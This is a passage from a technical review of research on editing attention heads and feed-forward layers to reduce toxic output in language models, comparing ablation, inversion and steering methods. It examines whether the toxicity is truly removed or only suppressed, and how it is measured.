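# Editing attention heads to remove toxicity: whether it returns by other routes, and whether it withstands adversarial prompts

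## How language models produce toxic text, and what editing an attention head means

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a sampling program picks one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Developers train these models on huge collections of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is abusive, so the models also learn to produce insults, slurs and threats. Researchers call such output toxic, a loose term that covers anything from swearing to hatred of an ethnic group.

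Retraining a model on cleaner text takes a lot of computation. Since about 2022, several research groups have tried to reduce toxicity with less computation by finding the few internal parts that push the model towards toxic words and changing only those. Attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, are a common target. Toxicity scores usually fall after the change, but it is harder to establish whether the toxicity is gone, because each head is only one of many contributors and the scores cover only the prompts tested.

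### Where the toxicity comes from

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models the first halves of sentences from the web and scored the toxicity of their continuations. One of the five was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that is still commonly used in this kind of work. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. It also produced toxic text without a prompt.

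Much of this depends on the training data. When the same team trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, the figure fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic text instead raised it to 77%.

### A token's score as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in the smallest GPT-2) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. An attention head copies a weighted mix of information from earlier positions in the text to the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

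At the end comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by a token's row gives that token's logit, its score before a last step (the softmax) turns scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too. Write $u_w$ for the row of token $w$, $e$ for the input vector, $a_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ for the output of the feed-forward layer in layer $\ell$:

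$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot e + \sum_h u_w \cdot a_h + \sum_\ell u_w \cdot m_\ell$$

Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, describe this step as moving the unembedding matrix inside the sum. For the smallest GPT-2, the sum has one input term, 144 head terms and 12 feed-forward terms. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) use the same decomposition to draw the model as a graph of 158 nodes, one for each term and one for the output.

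Most models normalise the final vector before the unembedding, dividing it by a measure of its own spread. That divisor depends on every component, so the terms add up exactly only if it is held fixed. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary*, leave normalisation out of their derivation and check that their findings hold with it.

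The softmax exponentiates the logits, so even a modest addition to a token's logit matters. A component that adds 2 to a slur's logit makes the slur about 7.4 times as likely relative to any token whose logit the component doesn't change.

Geva and colleagues also split each feed-forward output into a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the input determines only the weights. The smallest GPT-2 has about 36,000 of these vectors across its layers. Each vector has a dot product with every row of the unembedding matrix, so it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. For one vector, the highest-scoring tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators could match 37% of the top tokens in a sample to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors, so the method explains only part of what a feed-forward layer does.

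The formula shows only a head's direct effect. Later heads and feed-forward layers also take the head's output as part of their input, so changing $a_h$ also changes other terms in the sum. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) note both effects when they describe their edits in *Head Pursuit*.

### What counts as editing a head

"Editing a head" can mean any of several operations. In the table, $a$ is the head's normal output and $c = u_w \cdot a$ is its direct contribution to the logit of a toxic token $w$.

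| Operation | What takes the place of $a$ | Direct contribution to the toxic token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Disappears |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a dataset | Becomes the average |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input | Becomes whatever it was on that input |
| Sign inversion | $-a$ | Becomes $-c$ |
| Subtracting a token direction | $a - \lambda t$, with $t$ a direction for toxic tokens | Falls by $\lambda\, u_w \cdot t$ |
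| Adding a steering vector | $a + \alpha v$, with $v$ a direction that shifts behaviour | Changes by $\alpha\, u_w \cdot v$ |
| Changing weights | Whatever the new weights compute | No fixed formula |

The three ablations differ in how far they take the network from its normal state. Later layers learned during training to work with the head's usual outputs, and zero may be far from any of these. The average is closer to normal but does not vary with the text. Resampling uses a real output from the head, but one it produced for a different text.

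Sign inversion is a stronger edit than zero ablation. If the head adds 2 to a slur's logit, zero ablation lowers that logit by 2 and inversion lowers it by 4. Inversion also reverses everything else the head contributes, including what is unrelated to toxicity.

Subtracting a token direction is meant to be more selective. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) derive a toxic direction from the unembedding matrix and subtract it at a strength they can vary. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, though, they subtract it from the combined attention output of every layer that contains a flagged head. This also affects unflagged heads, so "head edit" is only a loose description. Li and colleagues make a narrower edit by cutting single connections between components, so that a head's output no longer reaches one later component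 but still reaches the rest.

Steering vectors are added in the same way, but $v$ need not come from the vocabulary. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a separate vector for each input and applies it at heads it identifies as causes of toxic output. It also uses those heads to guide fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights.

The operations in every row of the table except the last are normally applied while the model runs. Extra code intercepts the head's output and leaves the stored weights unchanged, so turning the code off restores the original model. Changes to the weights remain in the saved file until someone alters it again.

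Some run-time edits have an exact equivalent in the weights. Multiplying a head's output matrix by zero has the same effect as ablating the head on every input, and multiplying it by minus one has the same effect as inverting it. A fixed steering vector can be stored as a constant term, but one that depends on the input cannot, because code has to compute it for each input. Whether an edit is permanent therefore depends partly on how it is implemented, and making a run-time edit permanent does not make it more thorough.

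### How researchers measure toxicity

Many studies use the prompts that Gehman and colleagues released with their 2020 paper. They took 100,000 sentences from a web corpus, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They then reported the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

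These are worst-case measures, so an edit can change them less than it changes the average. On toxic prompts, GPT-2 gave at least one toxic continuation 88% of the time. If every continuation carried the same risk, that risk would be about 8%, and halving it would lower the 88% only to about 65%. The same edit may therefore appear as a halved average in one study and a modest drop in the worst case in another.

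Toxicity scores come from classifiers. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that readers would probably leave the conversation. To check the scores, they rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. Their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs, so the scores matched human judgement less closely on model output, which is what the API was being used to score.

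Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, review 241 papers that use or study the service. They report that it also misses implicit hate speech, where the offence depends on background knowledge. They dispute Gehman and colleagues' reading of a score as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a half-toxic dataset that resembles no real body of text. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the 2020 prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%, so edits scored in different years cannot safely be compared. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends after December 31, 2026.

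Head-editing studies often use Detoxify instead, an open-source set of classifiers that anyone can run and keep fixed. This solves the problem of silent updates, but Detoxify is not a fully independent measure of toxicity, because its makers trained it on comment data that Jigsaw released.

Counting words from a list is cruder than using a classifier, but easier to audit. Basile and colleagues use both. They leave some toxic words out when selecting which heads to edit, then test whether the edit also reduces the model's use of those words. A list can miss much toxic text. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanity and slurs, the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 88% to 81%.

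A model can also get a low toxicity score because it is broken. Researchers check for this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction penalty, called the loss, and lower is better. In one baseline, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 simply to do badly on toxic text. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.015, but its loss on ordinary text rose from 4.3 to 15.3. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity rose from about 71 to more than four million.

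The check can miss damage if it measures perplexity only on clean text. In the same study, a better fine-tuning baseline left the loss on ordinary web text almost unchanged but raised it from 4.6 to 7.4 on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage.

### Four reasons toxicity might survive

The worry about head edits rests on four premises:

1. Other components already write toxic tokens in the unedited model, alongside the edited head. These are parallel pathways.
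2. Other components may contribute more once somebody edits the head, an effect that researchers call self-repair.
3. The weights keep the capacity for toxic text.
4. Some prompts still draw toxic text from the edited model.

They need different tests because any one of them can be true when the others are false. Suppose a slur has a logit of 5, with 2 from a head and 3 from feed-forward layers. Ablating the head leaves 3. The feed-forward layers contribute the same amount as before, so nothing has compensated. Now suppose the head supplies all 5, and after the ablation a later layer that had contributed nothing supplies 3. The remaining logit is the same, but inspecting contributions in the unedited model would not have identified that layer. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to measure each component's contribution before and after the edit.

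Retained capacity is a property of the edited weights. A model could still have it when no component promotes a slur on any prompt, if a little further training would bring the behaviour back. If a developer removed the toxic associations from every component involved, the model could lack that capacity even if it once had many parallel pathways or had compensated for an earlier edit.

Even a model with no toxic associations left could repeat a slur that the user has typed, because copying from earlier text is a general skill. Except in cases of copying, a prompt that elicits toxic text proves that the model can still produce it, but failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the space of possible prompts is enormous. The prompts don't have to be attacks. Gehman and colleagues found 327 web prompts that led every model they tested, including detoxified versions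 of GPT-2, to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some were innocuous fragments that ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes toxic text less frequent, while removal takes away the model's capacity to produce it. A banned-word list is the simplest form of suppression. It sets the probabilities of certain words to zero at the output but leaves the computation before that point unchanged. Editing an attention head at run time acts earlier in the computation, but it also leaves the stored weights unchanged.

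Published papers do not always distinguish removing a capacity from suppressing it. Li and colleagues define "behavior removal" as a high loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour with no harm to unrelated behaviour. A model can meet that definition and still have the capacity, because the definition covers only performance on a set of texts. Wang and colleagues say their fine-tuning "permanently unlearns toxic representations". A lower toxicity score cannot establish this removal, since suppression would also lower the score.

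How much the difference matters depends on who has the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a run-time edit switched on, and its users can only send prompts. Suppression that withstands hostile prompts may therefore be enough for that company. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the edit out or retrain the model.

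## Edits to attention heads and how much toxicity they leave

Three research groups have published edits aimed at the attention heads behind toxic text. In their main results, roughly half to nine-tenths of the measured toxicity remained. The groups used different models, prompts and classifiers, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. None of the groups brought toxicity close to zero while keeping the text fluent.

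### Subtracting toxic words from one head

The earliest of the three is Pettyjohn's *Mind Your Manners*, a two-page conference paper from 2024. Pettyjohn tried to remove toxic words from individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads.

To find out which words each head promotes, Pettyjohn used lenses, a tool that Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues introduced in *Attention Lens* (2023). A lens is a linear map from one head's output to a score for every token in the vocabulary, trained so that the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Pettyjohn trained one lens per head. Together the lenses had about 5.5 billion parameters, 44 times as many as GPT-2 Small, and training them took about 1,440 GPU-hours.

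The method then has five steps:

1. Run 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts, taken from a collection of Wikipedia comments, through the model.
2. For each head, take the 50 tokens with the highest lens scores and count how many appear in a dictionary of toxic words.
3. Average the counts over the prompts and rank the heads.
4. Combine the toxic tokens found at the top-ranked head into one vector, called a memory, using their rows in the unembedding matrix.
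5. Multiply the memory by a chosen strength and subtract it from a head's output while the model writes.

Pettyjohn tried this on four heads, all in the last four of the model's 12 layers. The edit with the best trade-off cut the average toxicity score by about 29.1% and raised perplexity by 5.2%. Stronger edits lowered toxicity further but damaged the model's predictions more.

Pettyjohn also tried a shortcut that skipped the lenses and built the memory from the toxic dictionary alone. That broke the model. The arithmetic of the edit suggests a reason. If the memory is the sum of the rows $u_w$ for a set $S$ of toxic words, subtracting it at strength $\lambda$ changes the logit of any token $v$ directly by

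$$-\lambda \sum_{w \in S} u_v \cdot u_w$$

Any token, even a harmless one, loses some of its score if its row points partly in the same direction as the toxic rows. The loss may be small with a handful of words, but it can add up over a whole dictionary. This fits an observation on Pettyjohn's conference poster that memories with more tokens did more harm to the model's language.

In Globus Labs' *GLassBox*, subtracting toxic tokens from an attention head also disturbs the head's other functions, so the edit is less precise than the researchers' claim on their project page to "surgically remove" those tokens. Their poster lists "Attention heads are not completely toxic" among its takeaways.

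The selection rule may also pick heads that don't write the slurs near the top of their lists. A lens learns to predict the model's final output, including what later layers add, so a head may only help to predict a slur that a later component writes. The experiment had no random control either, such as making the same subtraction at randomly chosen heads or subtracting a random vector of the same size. It is therefore hard to know how much of the 29.1% depended on finding the right head.

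Pettyjohn (2025) extended this work in a Colorado School of Mines thesis, *Table manners at scale*. According to the abstract, Pettyjohn developed a lens that needs less compute and works on the much larger Llama 3 8B, and found that head edits "significantly reduce toxicity". The abstract gives no figures, and the university has embargoed the full text until November 11, 2026.

### Inverting heads that write along toxic directions

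Basile and colleagues compare head outputs directly with the unembedding matrix, which takes less computation than using lenses. They edited the developer's instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads.

They first needed a list of toxic words. They collected Mistral's responses to toxic prompts and had a second model, Llama 3.1, pick out the words that made them harmful. They then scored every head with a procedure called matching pursuit, which tries to rebuild the head's outputs from the unembedding rows of those words. Let $r_i$ be the part of the head's output on prompt $i$ that the procedure has not yet explained. At each step it selects the word $j$ that lines up best with the unexplained part over all prompts:

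$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_i |u_j \cdot r_i|$$

It then refits the weights of all the words selected so far, recalculates what is left and repeats, typically 50 times. A head's score is the share of the variation in its output that the selected words reproduce.

Because this score is a share of a head's output, a head with a small output can rank above one that adds far more to the logits of slurs but also has other effects. The score also ignores sign, so a head that consistently lowers the logits of toxic words can rank as high as one that raises them. Inverting a head that lowers them would make the model more toxic. The results suggest that, on balance, heads that raise these logits dominated the selection.

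The edit multiplies the output of the top 8, 16 or 32 heads by minus one. For comparison, Basile and colleagues inverted heads chosen by a simpler rule, the average logit each head gives to toxic words. They also inverted ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set and none in common with it.

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' set of web prompts, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a benchmark of prompts written to draw harmful responses from chat models. The table gives each result as a fraction of the unedited model's, so 1.00 means no change. The last column counts toxic words that were not used to select the heads.

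| Prompts | Heads inverted | Toxic outputs, matching pursuit | Toxic outputs, average logit | Toxic outputs, random heads (median) | Held-out toxic words, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
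| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Editing random sets of heads barely reduced toxicity and sometimes increased it, so the choice of heads matters. But with 32 selected heads inverted, the model still gave 66% as many toxic outputs as the original on the web prompts and 49% as many on the engineered ones. These remainders are large, given that inverting a head is a stronger edit than silencing it. On the web prompts, going from 16 heads to 32 brought almost no further reduction.

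Basile and colleagues made the web prompts harsher than in the original benchmark by starting each one with the instruction "Please complete the text, but don't say anything nice". The 0.66 was therefore measured on a model told to be unpleasant, and it may not apply to ordinary text completion. The TET prompts are the closest any of the three studies comes to an adversarial test, but their makers wrote them before this edit existed, and nobody revised them to get around it.

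Basile and colleagues may have selected heads using the same prompts they tested on. For toxicity, they report separating the words used for selection from those used for testing, but they don't report separating the prompts. In a separate experiment on trivia questions, they state that they selected heads on training questions and tested on different ones. If the toxic words came from responses to the test prompts, the selection was partly fitted to the test. The fall in held-out words makes it unlikely that the edit only blocked a fixed list of words, but the edit could still be fitted to the topics and style of those prompts.

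They also report no measure of fluency for the toxicity experiment, so toxicity could have fallen partly because the edit damaged the model's writing in general. In another of their experiments, inverting 32 random heads in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, reduced colour words in photo captions to 0.27 of their normal frequency, but caption quality also fell to 0.25 of normal. The random sets of heads in Mistral did not lower toxicity in this way. But heads selected for toxicity may matter more to the model than random ones, so this comparison cannot rule out some damage.

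In captioning experiments with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model built on Mistral-7B, inverting 32 selected heads reduced colour words to 0.14 of their usual frequency and words about emotions to 0.03, while caption quality stayed at or above 0.80 of normal. By contrast, held-out toxic words in Mistral fell only to 0.72 and 0.56. Part of the gap may arise because the colour and emotion tests counted the kinds of keywords that had guided the selection of heads. Toxicity is also a broader category than colour, since a model can be abusive with ordinary words, and many different heads may contribute to producing them.

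### Steering heads that track toxicity

Other researchers had already steered attention outputs away from toxicity without retraining. A 2023 method compared a model's attention outputs with and without a prefix that invited toxic text, then shifted the outputs in the direction opposite to the change the prefix caused. Later work adjusted the shift at each head according to how well that head's output separated toxic from harmless text. Inference-time intervention, a related method designed to make models more truthful, also selects heads by how accurately a simple classifier can predict truthfulness from their outputs.

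Wang and colleagues object that a head can carry information about toxicity without causing toxic output. They replace classifier accuracy with the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. Let $Z$ be a feature that is either present or absent, and let $Y(\cdot)$ be the outcome with the feature set one way or the other. Then

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(\text{present}) = \text{toxic and } Y(\text{absent}) = \text{not toxic}\big)$$

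If 40 of 100 texts would be toxic with a feature on and harmless with it off, the feature's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.4.

Calculating this exactly requires both outcomes for every text. A researcher can get them from a neural network by switching a head off and running the text again, but doing so for each of about 1,000 heads is slow. Wang and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound from activations recorded while the model processes toxic and non-toxic sentences. They fit a linear model that predicts whether text $i$ is toxic from the head's output and from a 32-number summary of the context that all heads share. Write $b_i$ for the amount by which the head's output moves the prediction away from its average, and $g_i$ for the amount by which the shared context does. The head's score is

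$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(b_i^2 + 2\, b_i g_i\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. A head ranks high if its output moves the prediction a lot.

Despite its causal name, the score comes from a statistical fit. It could be high for heads that detect toxicity in the preceding text as well as for heads that help generate it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully identified causes inside the model, and they rely on a separate masking test for direct evidence.

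For each selected head, the method computes a steering vector, which is the average difference between the head's outputs on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. During generation, it scales this vector by the head's normal variation and a strength $\alpha$, then adds it to the head's output. Global steering uses one vector per head for all inputs. Local steering builds a new vector for each input from the most similar examples in the data and blends it with the global one.

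The researchers tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters on three sets of sentences. Two of the sets, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, pair toxic and polite paraphrases written by another model, Vicuna-13B. In the third, ParaDetox, people rewrote toxic sentences politely. The researchers selected heads and computed vectors on one half of each set, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. This rules out overlap between the data used to make the edits and the data used to test them, which remains possible in the Mistral experiment.

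The table shows how much of the original average toxicity score remained after global steering.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73% | 72% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen-7B | 60% | 51% | 84% |

In three of the four models, steering helped least on ParaDetox, whose original sentences are the most openly toxic. For Vicuna-7B, toxicity on ParaDetox fell from 0.387 to 0.348, a drop smaller than the uncertainty of 0.066 that Wang and colleagues give for the baseline. They claim up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than earlier methods. That figure matches a gap of 0.0534 between two average scores for Qwen-7B, so it is in percentage points on the classifier's scale.

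Their best evidence that the choice of heads matters comes from local steering in LLaMA-3-8B. Steering 36 heads selected by PNS lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen by 30.9%, while steering 36 random heads with the same procedure lowered it by 2.1%. When the researchers kept the selected heads but scrambled the pairing of toxic and polite sentences, toxicity stayed close to its baseline.

The method may reduce toxicity less in larger models. In a test on Vicuna-13B, the toxicity score fell only from 0.213 to 0.204 in the best of four settings and rose slightly in another, though the researchers present the test as confirmation that the method generalises.

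### The cost of steering harder

Steering more heads, and steering them more strongly, brought toxicity close to zero in some cases. On ParaDetox, Wang and colleagues steered 72 heads of LLaMA-3-8B at double strength and lowered the toxicity score from 0.475 to 0.011, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 29.9. Another language model rated fluency on a scale from 0 (gibberish) to 2, and the average rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45. In Mistral-7B, steering 18 heads at normal strength cut toxicity to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.4 to 71.8.

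Low scores are weak evidence of detoxification when the text is this degraded. The result at moderate strength is more useful because the text is still readable, and most of the toxicity remains.

Even moderate steering affects more than toxicity. With 36 heads steered at normal strength, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 51.4% to 46.7%, and at double strength it fell to 40.6%. The heads that PNS selects evidently have other functions too.

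Wang and colleagues also had two raters, both authors of the paper, judge outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The toxic share fell from 0.240 for the unedited model to 0.184 after steering, a difference of about three outputs in 60. The raters disagreed on 13% of toxicity judgements, or about eight outputs in 60. The result is consistent with the classifier's, but the sample is too small to add much support.

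### Fine-tuning and transfer to other data

Wang and colleagues also trained the weights of the selected heads in LLaMA-3-8B, a step they describe as permanent unlearning. The training objective raises the heads' PNS scores to make them better indicators of toxicity, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is meant to separate toxic and harmless text more cleanly so that steering can act more precisely, but the objective does not directly lower the probability of toxic text.

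Such an objective concentrates information about toxicity in a few heads, and the results are consistent with this. On ToxiGen, fine-tuning alone lowered the toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.220 with 18 heads and to 0.231 with 36. Adding steering to the 36-head version lowered the score to 0.169. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the total fall in the 36-head version, although the researchers write that it captures most of the potential gain.

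Transfer between datasets worked better, at least in LLaMA-3-8B. Steering vectors from ToxiGen reduced its toxicity on Implicit Hate from 0.299 to 0.216, about as much as vectors made for that dataset did. They also transferred to ParaDetox. In Mistral-7B, the ToxiGen vectors lowered the ParaDetox score from 0.310 to 0.280 with five heads but left it unchanged with ten.

This transfer suggests that the vectors capture more than the quirks of one dataset. But in all three datasets, the model's task is to continue a short English sentence, and a user trying to make a chatbot produce abuse can write many other kinds of prompts.

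### Masking the top-ranked heads

Steering adds a new signal that later components can react to, even if the selected heads originally did little. Steering therefore cannot show how much toxicity those heads supplied before the edit. For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues masked the output of the top-ranked heads in LLaMA-3-8B, without steering, and measured toxicity on ToxiGen.

| Heads masked | Toxicity score, PNS ranking | Perplexity, PNS ranking | Toxicity score, classifier ranking | Perplexity, classifier ranking |
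|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 0.2499 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 12.94 | 0.2443 | 18.95 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 14.01 | 0.2577 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 15.40 | 0.2372 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 16.09 | 0.2392 | 30.53 |

The PNS ranking did better than ranking by classifier accuracy. Masking 12 heads chosen by classifier accuracy even made the model slightly more toxic. However, the test didn't include randomly chosen heads, so the effect of masking 36 random heads is unknown.

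The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. Masking the top 36, or 3.5% of them, lowered the average toxicity score by 16.4%, leaving about 84% of it. The score is an average of classifier ratings, so the share of outputs that are toxic may have changed by a different amount. The first six heads accounted for 6.9 points of the fall, more than one point each, while the last twelve accounted for about 0.3 points each. Steering the same number of heads cut the score by 26.8%, which suggests that the added vectors do more than cancel what the heads contribute.

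The edit also did some damage, raising perplexity by 24%, although Wang and colleagues describe the resulting perplexity as near the baseline. The fluency rating did not fall, so broken text probably does not account for most of the drop in toxicity.

It is tempting to read the 84% as the share that other components were already producing. The experiment cannot establish that. Suppose, as a simplification, that contributions to the toxicity score add up. Let $H$ be what the 36 heads contribute in the unedited model, $R$ what everything else contributes, and $\Delta$ the change in everything else once the heads are gone. The two measurements give

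$$H + R = 0.2499 \qquad\qquad R + \Delta = 0.2088$$

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so different values of $\Delta$ are consistent with the same toxicity of 0.2088 after masking. If $\Delta$ is zero, the heads contributed 0.0411 and the rest of the model contributed 0.2088 all along, through parallel pathways. If $\Delta$ is 0.10, the heads contributed 0.1411, more than half of the toxicity, and other components made up most of the loss after the masking. $\Delta$ could also be negative, if later components had depended on the masked heads for some of their own toxic output.

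None of the three studies reports the before-and-after contributions that would settle the matter.

### What the studies did not test

The table lists which checks each group reported for its toxicity edits.

| Check | Pettyjohn | Basile and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads as a control | No | Yes | For steering only |
| Separate data for selecting and testing | Not reported | Words only | Yes |
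| Text quality alongside toxicity | Perplexity | No | Perplexity and fluency ratings |
| Prompts engineered to draw out toxicity | No | Yes | No |
| Prompts revised or optimised against the edited model | No | No | No |
| Further training to bring toxicity back | No | No | No |
| Other components' contributions before and after | No | No | No |

Toxicity could survive an edit through hostile prompts, capacity left in the weights, compensation, or parallel pathways. The last three checks cover the first three of these, and the evidence for them has to come from other behaviours or other kinds of edit. We have a more direct comparison for parallel pathways.

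In their 2026 follow-up to the GPT-2 study, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the search for toxic heads on LLaMA-3-8B, where five heads carried about 35% of the toxic signal that their lenses detected. They also subtracted a toxic direction at six types of location in the network, including the feed-forward layers. The most effective locations were outside the attention heads in both LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-2, though they differed between the two models. In LLaMA-3-8B, the locations where toxicity was most visible tended to be worse places to intervene, but the rank correlation of −0.43 could easily be chance with only six types of location. The comparison between locations is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a search limited to attention heads, like all three of the earlier ones, can miss the best place to edit.

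## Toxicity written by feed-forward layers

An edit to attention heads can only remove the toxicity that passes through those heads. Nearly everything else in the logit sum comes from the feed-forward layers. Several research groups have found vectors in these layers that raise the scores of slurs and swear words, and they have lowered toxicity by editing the layers. None of them has measured how much of a toxic word's logit comes from the heads and how much from the feed-forward layers in a model with edited heads, so the feed-forward share is still unknown.

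### What a value vector adds

Geva and colleagues use "value vectors" for the fixed vectors in a feed-forward layer and "coefficient" for the weight the layer gives each one. A value vector favours the same group of tokens in every text, but how strongly it does so depends on its coefficient, which varies with the text.

Geva and colleagues then asked whether these layers choose words mainly by raising some tokens' scores or by lowering others'. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they compared cases where a feed-forward layer moved the model's eventual choice into first place with cases where it moved the leading token out of first place, looking each time at the ten most active value vectors. For tokens that rose to first place, the largest contribution from a single vector averaged 8.5 logits, and the mean contribution was 1.3. For tokens that lost first place, the mean contribution was only 0.1, so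 these tokens mostly lost it because others overtook them.

That suggested a way to reduce toxicity without finding any toxic vectors. The researchers picked ten value vectors whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 for every input. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors chosen using Perspective API for their non-toxic tokens reduced the share only to 52.7%.

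A few value vectors can therefore strongly affect the output. But the experiment doesn't show that the toxicity came from feed-forward layers, because strongly promoting polite words would also outweigh toxic contributions from attention heads. Geva and colleagues warn that the method leaves the information in the model unchanged and only alters how strongly it shows in the output.

### Vectors that promote toxic words

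Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Projecting Out the Malice*. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's activations, then ranked value vectors by how closely they align with the classifier's toxic direction. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the tokens that the top vectors favour include many obscenities, so feed-forward layers can evidently write toxic words themselves.

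Switching off the 500 most toxic of these vectors lowered the average toxicity score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. Duan and colleagues attribute the small effect to the remaining vectors. They found vectors that looked harmless but had obscenities among the tokens they most strongly suppressed. A negative coefficient reverses a vector's effect, so a vector of this kind promotes those obscenities when its coefficient is negative. A list of toxic vectors will therefore miss some of the vectors that can produce toxic text.

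Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not change the attention heads, so the heads may have produced some of the remaining toxicity. The researchers did not measure either contribution.

They then tried a broader edit, estimating a set of toxic directions and changing the feed-forward output matrices so that the edited layers could no longer write along them. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253, while removing the same number of random directions gave a score of 0.462. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. The drop in toxicity is good evidence that feed-forward layers contribute to toxicity in the unedited model, since removing random directions didn't lower the score. But 56% of the original score remained, which could be because heads also write toxic tokens or because the method missed some toxic directions.

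### How much one head can change

An invented example shows why several contributors make a single edit look weak. Suppose a model is choosing between a slur and a neutral word, and the slur leads by 3.8 logits. One attention head supplies 1.2 of that lead, and feed-forward layers and other heads supply the remaining 2.6. With only two candidates, the probability of the slur is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.8}} = 97.8\%$$

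Removing the head reduces the lead to 2.6. If nothing else changes, the probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.6}} = 93.1\%$$

The edit works as intended, lowering the odds in favour of the slur from about 45 to 1 to about 13 to 1. But the model will still produce the slur more than nine times out of ten, and every time if the program always picks the higher-scoring word. Inverting the head instead of removing it would reduce the slur's lead in score to 1.4, which still gives it a probability of 80%.

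If the slur's total lead were 1.2 and came entirely from this head, removing the head would have a much larger effect, lowering the slur's probability from 77% to 50%. The same edit can therefore work well on some prompts and barely on others, depending on what the other components contribute. None of this involves compensation, and the toxicity that remained in Wang and colleagues' masking test may not have involved it either.

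### Editing both kinds of component in the same models

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) used two methods to edit attention and feed-forward layers separately in five models of roughly one to three billion parameters: TinyLlama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2.

The first, Meow2X, works while the model runs. For each attention block and feed-forward layer, it records the average output on toxic prompts and on neutral ones, then sums the absolute differences between the two averages. It then scales down the blocks and layers with the largest totals, either all by the same factor or each in proportion to how concentrated its difference is in a few neurons.

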